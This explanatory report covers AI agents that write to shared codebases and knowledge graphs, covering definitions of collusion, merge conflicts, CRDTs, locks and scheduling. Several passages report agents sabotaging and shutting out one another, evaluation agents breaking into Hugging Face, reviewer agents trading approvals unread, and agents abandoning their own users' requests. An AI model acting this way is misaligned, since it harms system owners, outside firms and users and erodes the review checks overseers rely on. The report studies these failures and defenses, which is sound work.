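# Collusion and Conflict Among AI Agents That Write to a Shared Codebase or Graph

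## Shared codebases and graphs, and what collusion means

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools over many steps to pursue a goal someone has given it. Its principal is the person or organisation whose goal it is supposed to serve. Agents now write software, maintain documentation and update databases of facts, and several often work on the same material at once. That material sits in a shared system, a store that all of them can read and change, such as a code repository, a wiki or a knowledge graph. A knowledge graph is a database that holds facts as links between things.

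Most owners do not let an agent change a shared codebase or graph directly. The agent submits a proposal, which goes in only if it meets an acceptance rule. The rule may rely on automatic tests, a reviewer's approval, a vote, a judge's choice or an owner's decision. When several agents propose changes and others review them, the result depends on how the agents interact as well as on how good each is at its job. They may help or hinder each other. They may also settle on something the owner would have refused, which is roughly what people mean by collusion, although the word is hard to define.

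### A proposal in a code repository

For example, a company might run a small billing service whose code has two components: an invoice generator, which adds up what a customer owes, and a tax calculator, which the invoice generator calls. Agent A's task is to add customer discounts, and Agent B's is to change how the service rounds amounts to the cent. Agent C reviews what A and B submit.

The repository holds every file of the service and the history of all changes to them. One version, usually named "main", is the official one. Agent A reads main and then opens a branch, a separate line of changes that starts from the current state of main without altering it. On its branch, A writes the discount code, runs the tests it can find, and saves its work as commits, which are recorded sets of edits, each with a short message. A then opens a pull request, which is the usual way to propose adding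 changes to main. It shows the changes line by line and includes the reason for them. B does the same from its own branch, perhaps within the same hour.

A server now runs the project's tests, small programs that give the code known inputs and compare its outputs with the right answers. For example, three items at 19.99 must give an invoice of 59.97 before tax. C reads the edits, comments on them, and either approves them or asks for another version. If C asks for another version, A revises the branch, and the tests and review run again. When the pull request meets the acceptance rule, such as all tests passing and one approval, a person or a program merges the edits into main. If C or the owner refuses the pull request, it closes and main stays as it was.

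Agent A's copy of the code goes out of date when other agents merge changes while A works. If A opens a branch at nine and B's change merges at noon, A's branch is based on an outdated version of main, and nobody has yet tested the two changes together.

### A proposal in a knowledge graph

All three agents also write to a graph that records facts about the service's components, so that the next agent can look up how the parts fit together without reading all the code. The graph's nodes are things such as the invoice generator, the tax calculator and the payments team, and its edges are the links between them. Each entry is a statement with a subject, a relation and a value, and the value can be another node or a piece of data such as a number or a phrase. A well-kept graph also stores a source for every statement.

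| Subject | Relation | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice generator | depends on | Tax calculator | Import line in the invoice code |
| Tax calculator | rounds | each line of the invoice | Test file for the tax calculator |
| Tax calculator | has as its owner | Payments team | Ownership file in the repository |

The process is much the same as before. B reads the current statements about the tax calculator and prepares a batch of changes on a working copy: withdraw the statement that the component rounds each line, add one that it rounds the invoice total, and cite the new code as the source. Software checks the form of the batch, and can confirm that "depends on" links two components and that the graph has no second node for the same tax calculator under another name. A reviewer then reads the source, decides whether it supports the statement, and accepts or returns the batch.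 Some graphs and most wikis instead publish edits immediately and leave others to undo any that are wrong.

The graph has no equivalent of a failing test. A false statement about rounding doesn't crash anything, and it can remain for months while other agents build on it. Much of the checking that tests do in a repository therefore depends on the statement's source and on a reviewer opening it.

### Cooperation, miscoordination, conflict and collusion

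Suppose A and B submit matching changes within minutes of each other and C approves both at once. The owner cannot tell from the record whether the agents cooperated usefully or colluded. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, gives the most widely used classification of the possibilities. It sorts failures by whether the designer wants the agents to cooperate, and by whether the agents' objectives are identical, mixed or opposed. Useful cooperation is the case in which the designer wants the agents to cooperate and they do.

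Miscoordination happens when agents share a clear objective but fail to fit their actions together. Hammond and colleagues demonstrated this by training two language models on the driving conventions of different countries. One learned to pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle and the other to the left. The base models, without this training, failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulations, while the trained pair failed in 31 of 40, even though each convention works when everyone follows it. In the billing service, A might store amounts as whole cents while B stores them as decimal euros. Either format would work if both agents used it. Miscoordination is often easy to fix because agents with the same goal have no reason to mislead each other, so one can announce what it will do and the others can follow.

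In a conflict the agents' goals differ. Hammond and colleagues use the word broadly, for any outcome among agents with partly clashing goals that leaves room to make one of them better off without making another worse off. Let A's principal be the sales team, which wants every amount rounded down in the customer's favour, and B's the accounts team, which wants ordinary rounding. If A and B go on submitting changes that undo each other's, the service has no stable rule at all, and both teams would have preferred to lose the argument. (A "merge conflict", in programmers' speech, is a different matter. It means that two sets of edits overlap, which happens just as easily to agents with the same goal.)

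*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes an experiment in which such a conflict escalated. Researchers told three copies of one model to rewrite the same Python program, each in a different programming language, without telling any of them about the others. With every model tested, the copies soon mistook each other's work for deliberate obstruction and began to sabotage it and shut one another out. Across 120 runs per model, 98% of those with Mythos 5 ended in a truce, while most of those with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or did not end. The three users' requests were harmless in themselves, but they could not all be met, and the agents had no procedure for finding that out.

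Collusion falls on the other side of the division, where the designer does not want the agents to cooperate. Hammond and colleagues define it as unwanted cooperation between AI systems. The textbook case is firms that agree to keep prices high, but Hammond and colleagues allow that agents that are not rivals can also collude, if their shared goal is something they should not be doing. In the billing service, C might approve A's pull requests without reading them while A accepts C's graph entries without checking them. Both would finish their tasks sooner, but the company would lose two checks that it believes it has.

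This example also shows that the same two agents can cooperate in both wanted and unwanted ways. The company wants C to ask what a function is for and A to answer honestly, but it does not want them to cooperate on the verdict. Hammond and colleagues point out that several methods for making AI safe depend on AI systems not cooperating. Code review by agents is another such method.

### Whose goal counts

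A definition of collusion that rests on what somebody wants seems imprecise. *Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems* (Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues, 2023), a workshop paper that Hammond co-wrote, sets out a general formal account that tries to do without wants. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) restates its reasoning. People usually take collusion to involve a secret agreement, an intention to work together, and a benefit to the parties at someone else's expense. Foxabbott and colleagues keep only the benefit at someone else's expense. They drop secrecy because the harm is the same when the agreement is open, and intention because they do not want to assume that artificial systems have any.

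The formal version compares two joint policies, that is, two complete descriptions of how all the agents behave. Call the baseline $\pi$ and the suspect behaviour $\pi'$, and let $U^k(\pi)$ be the total reward that agent $k$ can expect under $\pi$, with later rewards discounted. Then $\pi'$ is *weakly collusive* relative to $\pi$ if there are at least two colluders and at least one victim, with no agent in both groups, such that

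$$U^j(\pi') > U^j(\pi) \text{ for every colluder } j, \qquad U^i(\pi') < U^i(\pi) \text{ for every victim } i.$$

It is *strongly* collusive if $\pi$ and $\pi'$ are also both Nash equilibria, meaning no agent could do better by changing only its own behaviour.

The weak version is easy to apply when outcomes are scored. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (Zeng and Rudzicz, 2026) applied it to a four-agent bluffing card game in which two agents had agreed to share a secret channel. Compared with the baseline, the pair's average reward rose from 10.33 to 31.80 and the other two agents' average fell from 3.89 to 3.06, so both inequalities hold. The paper did not test for strong collusion, arguing that language-model agents need not play equilibria.

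A billing service has no score, so the objections of Rose and colleagues matter here. The definition presupposes that every agent has a known utility, and it is not clear that language models have a consistent one. Rose and colleagues argue that relying on utilities also reintroduces something like intention. The definition also sorts agents into fixed colluders and victims, when the author of one pull request may well review the next. Most important for shared systems, the victim may not be an agent at all. Rose and colleagues cite the 2026 attack in which agents from an OpenAI evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The coordination left no agent worse off, and the damage fell on an outside firm. Similarly, when A and C trade approvals, they harm the company that owns the billing service. Adding that company as a further player could repair the definition, but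 its utility would have to reflect what the billing service is for, so the definition would again depend on the owner's goal.

*Collusion is just cooperation that you don't like*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the same point from the victim's side. Suppose one AI system tries to break into a data centre, and a second system notices and tells the human staff, who shut the first one down. The second system and the staff have cooperated and are both better off, while the first system has lost, so by the victim test they colluded against it. The only reason nobody would call this collusion is that we side with the staff.

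Some readers of the post replied that secrecy does separate collusion from cooperation. On their view, agents are colluding if they hide what they are doing and cooperating if they would willingly tell an outsider. An observer can sometimes check this, but the test gives odd results. Friends who plan a surprise party keep a secret without colluding, and people readily called the Hugging Face attack collusion even though the agents seldom seemed concerned to hide from humans. The post's author grants that secrecy is a fair working test for safety research as long as humans are the stronger party, because the most dangerous coordination would then have to be hidden.

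For a shared system, it seems better to accept that the definition of collusion is relative and to state what it is relative to. *Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that are supposed to work as a team. It defines collusion as coordination by a coalition, a subset of the agents, to steer the outcome away from the objective the system is meant to serve. Collusion can then be measured as regret, the shortfall from the best available result. In general terms, collusion is coordination among agents that serves a goal of theirs against the goal for which the owner set up the system.

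Under that definition, the same act can be collusion in one setting and not in another. Anthropic's researchers gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to look for security flaws in open-source software and check each other's findings, so the researchers wanted the agents to post their discoveries. In the Hugging Face case, agents also shared their findings on a message board, but Anderson (2026) stresses in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that those agents were meant to work independently.

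Collusion is defined relative to someone's goal, but once the company has said that C must judge A's code on its merits, whether C did so is a question of fact. Cases are harder when nobody has said whose goal comes first. In several of Anthropic's runs with three rival rewrites, the agents held a performance contest between the languages, and the losing agents abandoned what their own users had asked for. That is a sensible settlement for the program's owner, but a losing user could fairly complain that their agent had made a deal against their interests.

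### Same model, same choice

Agents can also act alike without coordinating. When Anthropic started 30 agents on the same model at the same time and asked them to build a game, 18 named their branch "mvp-game-loop". In a writing exercise with no set subject, agents in separate runs gave their first story the same title. Identical branch names from 18 human programmers would suggest a prior agreement, but they are close to what one should expect from copies of one model with nearly the same instructions.

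Hammond and colleagues explain in a footnote that if two agents' decisions are correlated, information must have reached both, but it may have come from a common cause rather than from one agent to the other. Shared training is one such cause. Suppose that A, B and C run on the same model. A and B each propose deleting the same slow test of the tax calculator, and C approves both proposals. This looks like a conspiracy to remove the test, but the agents may have exchanged no messages and been unaware of one another.

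The definitions differ on this case. If A and B both gain and the company counts as a player that loses, the deletion meets the weak criterion of Foxabbott and colleagues, whether or not A and B communicated. Rose and colleagues require communication, and without it they would call the deletion only coordination. They count indirect communication, including observing what others have done, so they would call it collusion if B had read A's pull request first. Anthropic's pricing experiments are a similar borderline case, because agents with no direct channel still matched each other's prices to the penny through a public list of offers. Ideally, Rose and colleagues would also require that the agents would not have taken the harmful action without the messages. That would separate the cases cleanly, but testing it means rerunning the episode without the messages, which an observer can seldom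 do, so they settle for a weaker test that looks for communication together with harmful action.

Agents may also cooperate in a way that falls between coincidence and agreement. An agent that knows it faces a copy of itself may reason that the copy will choose as it does, and cooperate for that reason alone. Some decision theorists defend this reasoning for the prisoner's dilemma, the game in which each of two players gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does. Their defense doesn't establish how often today's agents reason this way, and similar agents don't always help each other. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma that Anthropic ran, the agents could talk, but they all arrived at the same strategy and betrayed one another at the same time, which left them all worse off.

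The owner's remedy depends on whether the agents are coordinating or just share the same tendencies. Closing a private channel may stop agents that coordinate by message, but it will do nothing about three copies of a model that share a bias against the same test. The owner then needs a reviewer that is likely to judge differently, so Anderson recommends building monitors on a different model from the agents they watch, preferably one from a different family.

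## Detecting and merging conflicting changes

Agents A and B both branched from main at nine o'clock and changed the billing service without seeing each other's work. Their edits have to be combined before both sets can go into main. Most code repositories do this with Git, the version-control program that GitHub and similar sites run on. Git is good at detecting overlapping edits, but it doesn't analyze what the code means.

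### The three-way merge

Comparing A's version of a file with B's is not enough to combine them. If A's copy contains a line that B's lacks, either A added it or B deleted it, and the right result is the opposite in each case. Git therefore looks up the common ancestor, the latest version that both branches share, and compares each branch with that. Here the ancestor is main as it stood at nine. Suppose the service keeps four settings in one file:

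| Common ancestor | A's version | B's version | Combined result |
|---|---|---|---|
| discount = none | discount = customer rate | discount = none | discount = customer rate |
| currency = EUR | currency = EUR | currency = EUR | currency = EUR |
| due = 30 days | due = 30 days | due = 30 days | due = 30 days |
| round = each line | round = each line | round = invoice total | round = invoice total |

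Git goes through the file section by section. It keeps the ancestor's text where neither branch changed it. Where only one branch changed the text, Git takes that branch's version, as with the discount and the rounding here. If both branches made the same change, Git applies it once.

When both branches change the same stretch in different ways, Git has no rule for choosing between them. If A had also edited the last line, to "round = each line after discount", Git would have reported a textual conflict, written both A's and B's versions into the file between marker lines, and left the decision to a person or another agent. Git also reports a conflict when one branch edits a file that the other deletes, or when both create a file with the same name and different contents.

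### When a clean merge is wrong

A merge can also go through without warning and produce a broken program. Suppose the service has a function, `invoice_total`, that returns what a customer owes in cents and has two callers. Agent A changes the function to return euros and updates both callers. Meanwhile, Agent B writes a payment reminder in a new file. The reminder calls `invoice_total`, divides by 100 to get euros, and prints the result.

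| | A's branch | B's branch | After the merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| `invoice_total` returns | 59.97 | 5997 | 59.97 |
| The reminder | does not exist yet | divides by 100 | divides by 100 |
| The customer is asked for | – | 59.97 euros | 0.60 euros |

Agents A and B edited different files, so Git merges their work without reporting a conflict. In this semantic conflict, each branch was correct on its own, but the merged program bills customers for about a hundredth of what they owe.

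Several checks could catch the conflict under the right conditions. B's test of the reminder passes on B's branch alone but will fail if the server runs it on the merged code, unless the test replaces `invoice_total` with a stand-in that always returns 5997. Such stand-ins are common in tests. Some projects use a merge queue, which combines each approved pull request with the newest main and reruns the tests before merging it. A type checker, which checks what kind of data each function takes and returns, would help only if the code treats cents and euros as different types rather than as plain numbers. If A had renamed the function `invoice_total_euros`, B's call to the old name would have failed immediately with an error. Reviewer C would have to look at the two proposals together or search the merged code for callers, because B's reminder did not exist when A searched.

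A stricter test checks what an agent read as well as what it wrote. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026) is based on the idea that an agent's edit is safe only if the files it read did not change while it worked. Under that rule, B's reminder would need to be checked again, provided B had opened the file containing `invoice_total`. The rule causes false alarms, since most edits to a file do not affect every agent that has read it.

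Xia, Wu and Park (2026), in *Passes Alone, Fails Together*, built a benchmark for this kind of failure. They run one set of tests on A's change alone, on B's change alone and on the two merged, and count only the failures that are new in the merged code:

$$\Delta = \left| F_{\text{merged}} \setminus (F_A \cup F_B) \right|$$

where each $F$ is the set of failing tests. In their artificial tasks an agent wrote small functions that called four existing helper functions, while a prepared change altered up to four of those helpers. When the change renamed helpers or added a required argument, an agent that had not seen it broke on every altered helper, every time. A message of about 130 tokens, or roughly a hundred words, describing the change cut the average number of failures from 2.50 to 0.04. Changes to the type of value a helper returned, which come closest to the switch from cents to euros,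 were more stubborn. Agents that had seen the new version still averaged 0.13 failures per run.

Xia and Wu's team then made the same kinds of change to 12 real helper functions in Django, a widely used web framework. The changes merged cleanly, but the resulting code failed in 105 of 108 runs. A message about the other change prevented the failure in 82% of runs. This is encouraging, but the message described a finished change completely and accurately, which an agent still working on its change could not do.

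These results don't measure how often semantic conflicts happen, because the tasks forced the agent to call something that had changed. When Xia and colleagues had agents separately redo both tasks from 417 pairs of real Django pull requests, only 1 of 834 runs showed a conflict of this kind. Their first count was much higher because some agents had edited the test files and the merged code was run against tests that the separate changes had not faced. Conflicts may have been rare only because developers and reviewers had already made these changes fit together before they entered the project's history. A better estimate would need records of agents' parallel work from before anyone reviewed or repaired it.

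### How often agents' pull requests conflict

Textual conflicts are much easier to count, since anyone can merge two old pull requests again. Xu, Subramanian and Karthik (2026), in *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub*, studied 33,596 pull requests by five agent products, including OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's Copilot, in 2,807 public repositories. Of the pull requests, 79.4% were open at the same time as another agent pull request in the same repository. But only 40.2% of the repositories had any such overlap, and the ten busiest accounted for 91.4% of all overlapping pairs.

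To keep those ten from dominating the result, Xu's team drew one pair of pull requests from each repository, 747 in all, and replayed the merges with Git. They could test 716 pairs. Conflicts occurred in 119 of the 601 pairs (19.8%) where both pull requests came from the same product, and in 48 of the 115 pairs (41.7%) where they came from different products. Only 0.5% of all overlapping pairs involved different products, so 19.8% is the better guide to what a typical project faced. The data run from December 2024 to July 2025, and both the agents and the way people deploy them have changed considerably since.

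Program code made up 84.4% of the conflicting files, and lists of the outside packages a project depends on made up 3.9%. In 57.6% of cases, the two pull requests had edited the same part of a file differently. In another 26.8%, one had changed a file that the other had deleted, and in 15.1% both had created the same file with different contents. The last two kinds suggest that the agents had different plans for the project's structure, which is harder to repair than conflicting edits to the same lines.

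The same three researchers no longer think the 41.7% and 19.8% figures can show that mixing products doubles the conflicts. The mixed pairs and the same-product pairs came mostly from different repositories, and some repositories may be more prone to conflict. Their October 2026 paper, *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (Subramanian, Xu and Karthik, 2026), therefore compares the two kinds of pair within the 60 repositories that had a testable pair of each. The mixed pairs conflicted in 26 cases (43.3%) and the same-product pairs in 17 (28.3%).

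The comparison depends on the 21 repositories where only one of the two pairs conflicted, which was the mixed pair in 15 and the same-product pair in 6. If mixing products made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 8% of the time (p = 0.078), so the comparison does not establish that mixing increases conflicts. Some products also conflict more than others regardless of which product they are paired with. Based on how often each product conflicts with itself, Subramanian and colleagues would expect 37.4% of the mixed pairs to conflict, not far below the 41.7% they observed. Mixing may still increase conflicts, since sixty repositories are too few to rule that out. But Anderson advises using monitors from another model family, and these results give an owner no good reason to avoid doing the same for reviewers, especially since the figures cover agents that write changes,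 not agents that review them.

The reanalysis also shows that lists of edited files predict conflicts poorly. In 79 of the 167 conflicting pairs (47.3%), the two pull requests had no listed file in common. This can happen when the two branches start from different versions of main. Suppose A branches at nine and edits the tax calculator. At eleven, someone else merges a change to the same lines into main, and at noon B branches from the new main and edits only an email template. B's pull request lists only the template because it shows B's differences from main at noon. But when Git merges A's branch with B's, it compares both with their common ancestor, which is main at nine. Compared with that version, B's branch also contains the eleven o'clock change, which conflicts with A's.

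Subramanian's team checked this explanation by applying only each pull request's own edits to the common ancestor. They could do this for 48 of the 79 pairs, and all 48 then merged cleanly. Some of these conflicts may be between one outdated branch and main, as in the example, but the data do not show how many. Such conflicts with the target branch are common. In *AgenticFlict* (2026), a dataset by Ogenrwot and Businge, 27.67% of the more than 107,000 agent pull requests tested conflicted with their target branch.

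A language model that saw only the file lists found 2 of the 79 hidden conflicts. A trial merge on a local copy checks for conflicts directly and took a median of 0.02 seconds, so testing all 190 pairs of twenty open pull requests would take about four seconds. Predicting conflicts is worthwhile only when the check is slow, such as building the program and running a long set of tests for every pair.

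After Git reports a conflict, someone must write the final text, and they often keep one side's version. Subramanian's team compared 1,469 conflicting passages with the text each project had after merging both pull requests. The final text matched the later pull request's version in 49.6% of passages and the earlier one's in 28.4%. In 23.8%, it matched neither version nor a simple combination of the two, so the project had needed something new. The projects' choices were not necessarily right.

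### Structures that always converge

Some shared systems avoid merge conflicts by using a conflict-free replicated data type, or CRDT. Each agent can edit its own copy of the data, and all copies become identical once every edit has reached all of them, whatever order the edits arrive in. A simple example is a set to which agents can only add items. Merging two copies keeps every item that appears in either one, and the result does not depend on which copy comes first or whether an item arrives twice.

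A CRDT for text gives every character a permanent identity and records an insertion as "put this after that character". A numbered position such as 40 would become wrong as soon as someone typed at position 10. A deletion marks characters as gone. If two agents insert text at the same spot, a fixed rule, such as comparing their identifiers, decides whose text comes first on every copy. Collaborative online editors often work this way.

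The CRDT guarantees only that every copy ends up with the same characters. Suppose a code comment reads "amount in cents", and agent A replaces "cents" with "euros" at the same moment that agent B replaces it with "pence". Both deletions remove the old word and both insertions survive, so every copy may now read "amount in eurospence". Git would have stopped and reported a conflict. The CRDT's merge is correct by its own standard because the copies match, but the agents get no warning that their edits conflicted.

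Cho and Lee (2026), in *AgentRoom*, put coding agents in such a workspace and gave them tools to claim files, post messages and see each other's activity. They compared this arrangement with five others on one hard task, a financial ledger of at least 15 files, using the same model throughout. That model also scored the results from 0 to 1.

| How the agents worked | Mean quality | Runs |
|---|---|---|
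| In sequence, through three phases | 0.333 | 6 |
| Two in separate folders, files combined afterwards | 0.456 | 12 |
| One agent alone | 0.544 | 32 |
| Two in a shared CRDT workspace | 0.575 | 11 |
| The same, with instructions to collaborate | 0.588 | 7 |
| The same, with tools for claims and messages | 0.669 | 14 |

The CRDT workspace alone did barely better than a single agent and used about twice the computing. Cho and Lee write that with only the merging layer, "agents converge on bytes but not on intent". In the lower half of the table, the largest improvement comes with the tools for claims and messages, but the groups are so small that it could be chance, and Cho and Lee claim only the order of the averages. The gap between 0.456 and 0.669 is a firmer result (p = 0.003), but it does not show that a CRDT beats Git, because the combining program kept the later file when both folders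 contained one of the same name. One agent's main server file could therefore silently replace the other's, whereas a three-way merge would at least have reported that both agents had created the file.

### Contradictions in a shared graph

Shared graphs and agent memories often have no branches, and agents write directly to the live store. If the store keeps whichever write comes last, earlier ones are lost. In a small test in *S-Bus* (2026), four agents wrote to the same entry at once, and a silent overwrite occurred in all 20 trials. The usual remedy is a version number on each entry. An agent sends its change with the version number it read, and the store rejects the change if the entry's number is now different.

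Version numbers do not help when a conflict spans several entries. *CoAgent* (2026) describes two agents that worked on a live computer cluster at the same time and left it in a state that running them one after the other, in either order, would not have produced. Database engineers have long used that comparison as their standard of correctness. *Multi-Agent Memory from a Computer Architecture Perspective* (2026) argues that nobody has yet defined an equivalent standard for memory that agents share.

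In a graph, two statements can also contradict each other without touching the same entry. For example, one agent may add that the tax calculator rounds each line, and another that it rounds the invoice total. A program that only compares text would treat these as two compatible additions. To detect the contradiction, the software needs a rule that "rounds" can have only one value, while "depends on" can have many. It must also allow for statements that differ but don't conflict, because they are true at different dates or because one is more specific, as with "payments team" and "finance department". *MemGraphRAG* (2026) treats conflicts of logic, time and level of detail as separate cases, and its conflict-resolving agent checks the source of both statements before it decides.

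Duplicate entities hide contradictions. If one agent calls a component "tax calculator" and another creates a node called "VAT module" for the same thing, the two nodes can hold different rounding rules without a conflict showing in either. Software has to match the names before it can compare the facts. *KARMA* (Lu and Wang, 2025) does this by turning each name into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and looking for the closest existing node. If no node is within a set threshold, the system treats the name as new. Loosening the threshold catches more duplicates but also merges more things that are different.

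Lu and Wang's system uses nine kinds of agent to read medical papers and add facts to one graph. When a new fact contradicts an old one, an agent judges the pair, and the system either discards the new fact or sends it to a human expert. This protects the graph from bad additions but favours existing facts, even when they are wrong. On 1,200 papers, the system found up to 38,230 new entities, and its checks removed 18.6% of conflicting links. A language model rated 83.1% of the new facts as likely to be correct. There was no human answer key, and the rating model was also one of the three models tested as the agents, so it may have missed some errors of the kind it makes itself.

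Constraint checks find statements that break a rule, such as that a component has exactly one owner, a dependency links two components, or an amount has a currency. They take little compute and need no language model, but they miss false statements that break no rule. For example, they would not flag "The tax calculator rounds each line" after B's change has made it false.

All these checks also assume that both statements reach whatever compares them. In *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) planted 73 contradictory figures in sets of business documents and asked agents to report problems. A single agent read both figures in 50.2% of cases and flagged the contradiction in 16.2%. When a lead agent had to rely on reports from workers it sent to read the documents, the workers between them read both figures in 68.7% of cases, but the team flagged the contradiction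 in only 13.2%. Most of the loss came in the reports. Workers passed on both figures for only 35.2% of the pairs they had found, and a worker that had seen only one figure had no reason to think it was important.

The team did better than the single agent when one worker happened to read both figures (34.2% against 22.5%), but worse when two workers each read one (10.0% against 18.9%). Letting the lead choose whether to delegate gave the best overall rate, 24.2%. For a shared graph, this supports having agents record each statement with its source, so that software can compare all the statements, instead of passing summaries to one another.

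### Overwriting a statement or keeping both

When a contradiction is found, the store can replace the old statement or keep both. Overwriting gives every reader one answer, but it destroys the evidence if the new statement is wrong. Wikidata, the public knowledge graph that supplies facts to Wikipedia, keeps both. Editors attach sources and dates to each statement and give it one of three ranks: preferred, normal or deprecated. In the billing graph, this might look as follows.

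| Statement about the tax calculator | Rank | Dates | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| rounds the invoice total | preferred | from 12 May | B's merged code |
| rounds each line | normal | until 12 May | earlier test file |
| rounds to whole euros | deprecated | – | mistaken wiki page |

A simple Wikidata query returns only the preferred statement, and a reader who wants the history can request the rest. A fact that used to be true keeps its normal rank with an end date, while "deprecated" is for claims that editors consider wrong. Keeping deprecated claims visible makes the next agent less likely to add one again after finding it on a mistaken wiki page. Wikidata's constraint checks likewise mostly warn editors instead of blocking them, because a rule such as "one value only" always turns out to have exceptions. *Less Context, More Accuracy* (2026) describes a simpler design for agents, which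 marks an outdated fact as no longer valid but still lets them look up what was true on a given date.

*StateFuse* (Volkov, Li and Luo, 2026) combines this approach with a CRDT. Agents can only add claims, or retractions of earlier claims, to its memory, so two copies merge by pooling all their entries. If one branch has recorded a project deadline of 25 March and another 26 March, both claims survive the merge, and the software shows them to the reader as a conflict. The reader may pick one or decline to answer, but the choice does not alter the record. A CRDT for text, by contrast, hides a conflict by merging the edits into a garbled word.

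Volkov and colleagues' design correctly answered 97.5% of 282 questions with conflicting evidence, as did a memory that kept only the latest value. The newest fact was usually the right one, so overwriting older values did no harm. Only the designs that kept both values could show that there had been a contradiction. When the systems were told to abstain in doubtful cases, accuracy fell to 64.9% because they declined many questions they would have got right. Keeping both values helped in a simulated task where agents could check a fact before acting on it. Agents whose memory preserved the conflict always succeeded, while those whose memory had overwritten one value succeeded 60% of the time and acted confidently on false information in the other 40%. A simple list of all the values did as well as the full design.

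Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a similar idea in *LatticeMind*. Their memory labels every item as proposed, confirmed, contested or superseded. When agents record conflicting facts about software, the stronger source wins, so a code change outranks a person's note. If the sources are equally strong, the newer claim wins. A language model decides only if neither rule settles the conflict. In their tests on 75 questions whose sources disagreed, a version of this memory reached 97% accuracy, compared with 61% for a majority vote among agents.

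The two results are compatible if they concern different kinds of questions, as they seem to. Keeping the newest value is hard to beat when new facts replace old ones, but Zhou and colleagues study cases where a recent source can be misleading, so a system has to weigh the evidence. Their test is small and uses one model. On constructed histories of software projects, the memory also did well, with 0.83 of its answers correct against 0.70 for a summary that a model kept up to date. On histories from a real repository, however, it scored 0.51, while a plain one-pass summary scored 0.61. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the memory's fixed slots for facts missed commit details that the summary kept.

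## Dividing the work before changes are proposed

Merging and checking reveal a clash only after two agents have done the work, so someone has to discard part of it. Less work is wasted if A and B learn before they start that they both plan to change how the billing service handles amounts. Agents can coordinate in advance by claiming tasks, locking files, following a planner's schedule or writing to each other.

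### Claims and locks

The simplest arrangement is a task list that every agent can read. Agent A writes its name beside "add customer discounts", and agent B sees the name and picks something else. This works only if B looks at the list first. A lock is stricter. Agent A requests exclusive access to the tax calculator's file, and the software blocks B's edits to it until A releases the lock.

If A crashes while holding the lock, nobody can edit the file. The usual remedy for a stale lock is a lease, a lock that expires after a set time unless its holder renews it. A short lease may expire while A is still working, but a long one keeps the other agents waiting after A has crashed. Locks can also cause starvation, in which one agent never gets a turn because others keep getting the lock first. A lock on the file that contains `invoice_total` also does not stop B from writing a new file that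 calls the function and expects cents.

Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, tried having agents of equal status coordinate through one shared file with locks. Agents held locks too long, failed to release them, or changed the file without taking the lock. Twenty agents slowed to the throughput of two or three because they spent most of their time waiting. Cursor then let agents read freely and rejected a write if the state had changed since the agent read it, which is similar to checking version numbers in a shared graph. This was more robust, but the agents now avoided hard tasks and made small, safe changes. These are a company's observations of its own system, not a controlled comparison, though engineers would expect these failures.

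Even a perfect lock leaves a gap, because it keeps no record of finished work. Suppose A corrects the rounding at ten and releases the lock. At eleven B finds the lock free and makes the same correction again. Sarkar (2026), in *Before the Pull Request*, measured this with a system that stores leases and a log of every agent's actions inside the Git repository. Each entry names the agent behind it, agents can sign their entries, and the copies of the log merge as a conflict-free replicated data type. These are the results with 32 simulated agents:

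| Arrangement | Completed work that repeated a finished task | Conflicting edits | Different tasks finished per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coordination | 78% | 410 | 2.33 |
| Locks only | 64% | 138 | 3.84 |
| Locks and a shared record of finished tasks | 0% | 48 | 8.00 |

In a separate run with more competition for each task, Sarkar counted 128 cases of starvation with locks alone and 12 with the shared record, presumably because agents stopped queueing for tasks that another agent had already done.

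Sarkar's agents were short scripts, not language models, and their tasks were abstract units with no code in them. In the third arrangement, the script looks up each task and skips it if another agent has finished it, so the 0% follows from the script's rules. The finding that locks cannot prevent repeated work should hold for real agents, since it depends only on what a lock does. The 78% and 64% depend on the number of tasks and how the scripts chose among them, and Sarkar expects different figures on real projects. A language model might also fail to check the log or to recognize that "fix cent rounding" and "correct invoice totals" are the same task. The leases are advisory, so agents can ignore them, and Sarkar has not yet measured how often agents would.

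### A planner that schedules the edits

A planner divides the work before any agent starts. Muku (2026), in *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents*, treats this as a scheduling problem. For each task $w$, the planner receives the set $\sigma(w)$ of files that the task will change and the set $c(w)$ of things it relies on, such as a function or a data format. It then applies two rules:

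$$\sigma(w_i) \cap \sigma(w_j) \neq \varnothing \;\Rightarrow\; \text{do not run } w_i \text{ and } w_j \text{ together}$$

$$\sigma(w_i) \cap c(w_j) \neq \varnothing \;\Rightarrow\; \text{merge } w_i \text{ before } w_j$$

In the billing service, A's change to `invoice_total` and B's payment reminder are in different files, so both agents can work at once. But the reminder relies on that function, so the planner schedules A's change to merge first and tells B from the start to expect euros.

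Muku's benchmark, NP-Bench, compares this planner with no coordination and with a detector that warns an agent after another agent edits a file relevant to its task. Over nine scripted scenarios, the merged code worked in one without coordination, in four with the detector and in all nine with the planner. The one success without coordination was a control with unrelated tasks. The detector did as well as the planner when one task followed another. When the agents worked at the same time, the warning came after the edit and was useless.

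The agents' edits are scripted in these scenarios too, so a simulated agent makes the right edit whenever it gets a warning in time or an assignment from the planner. The nine-out-of-nine result therefore confirms that the schedules were correct, but not that a language model would follow them.

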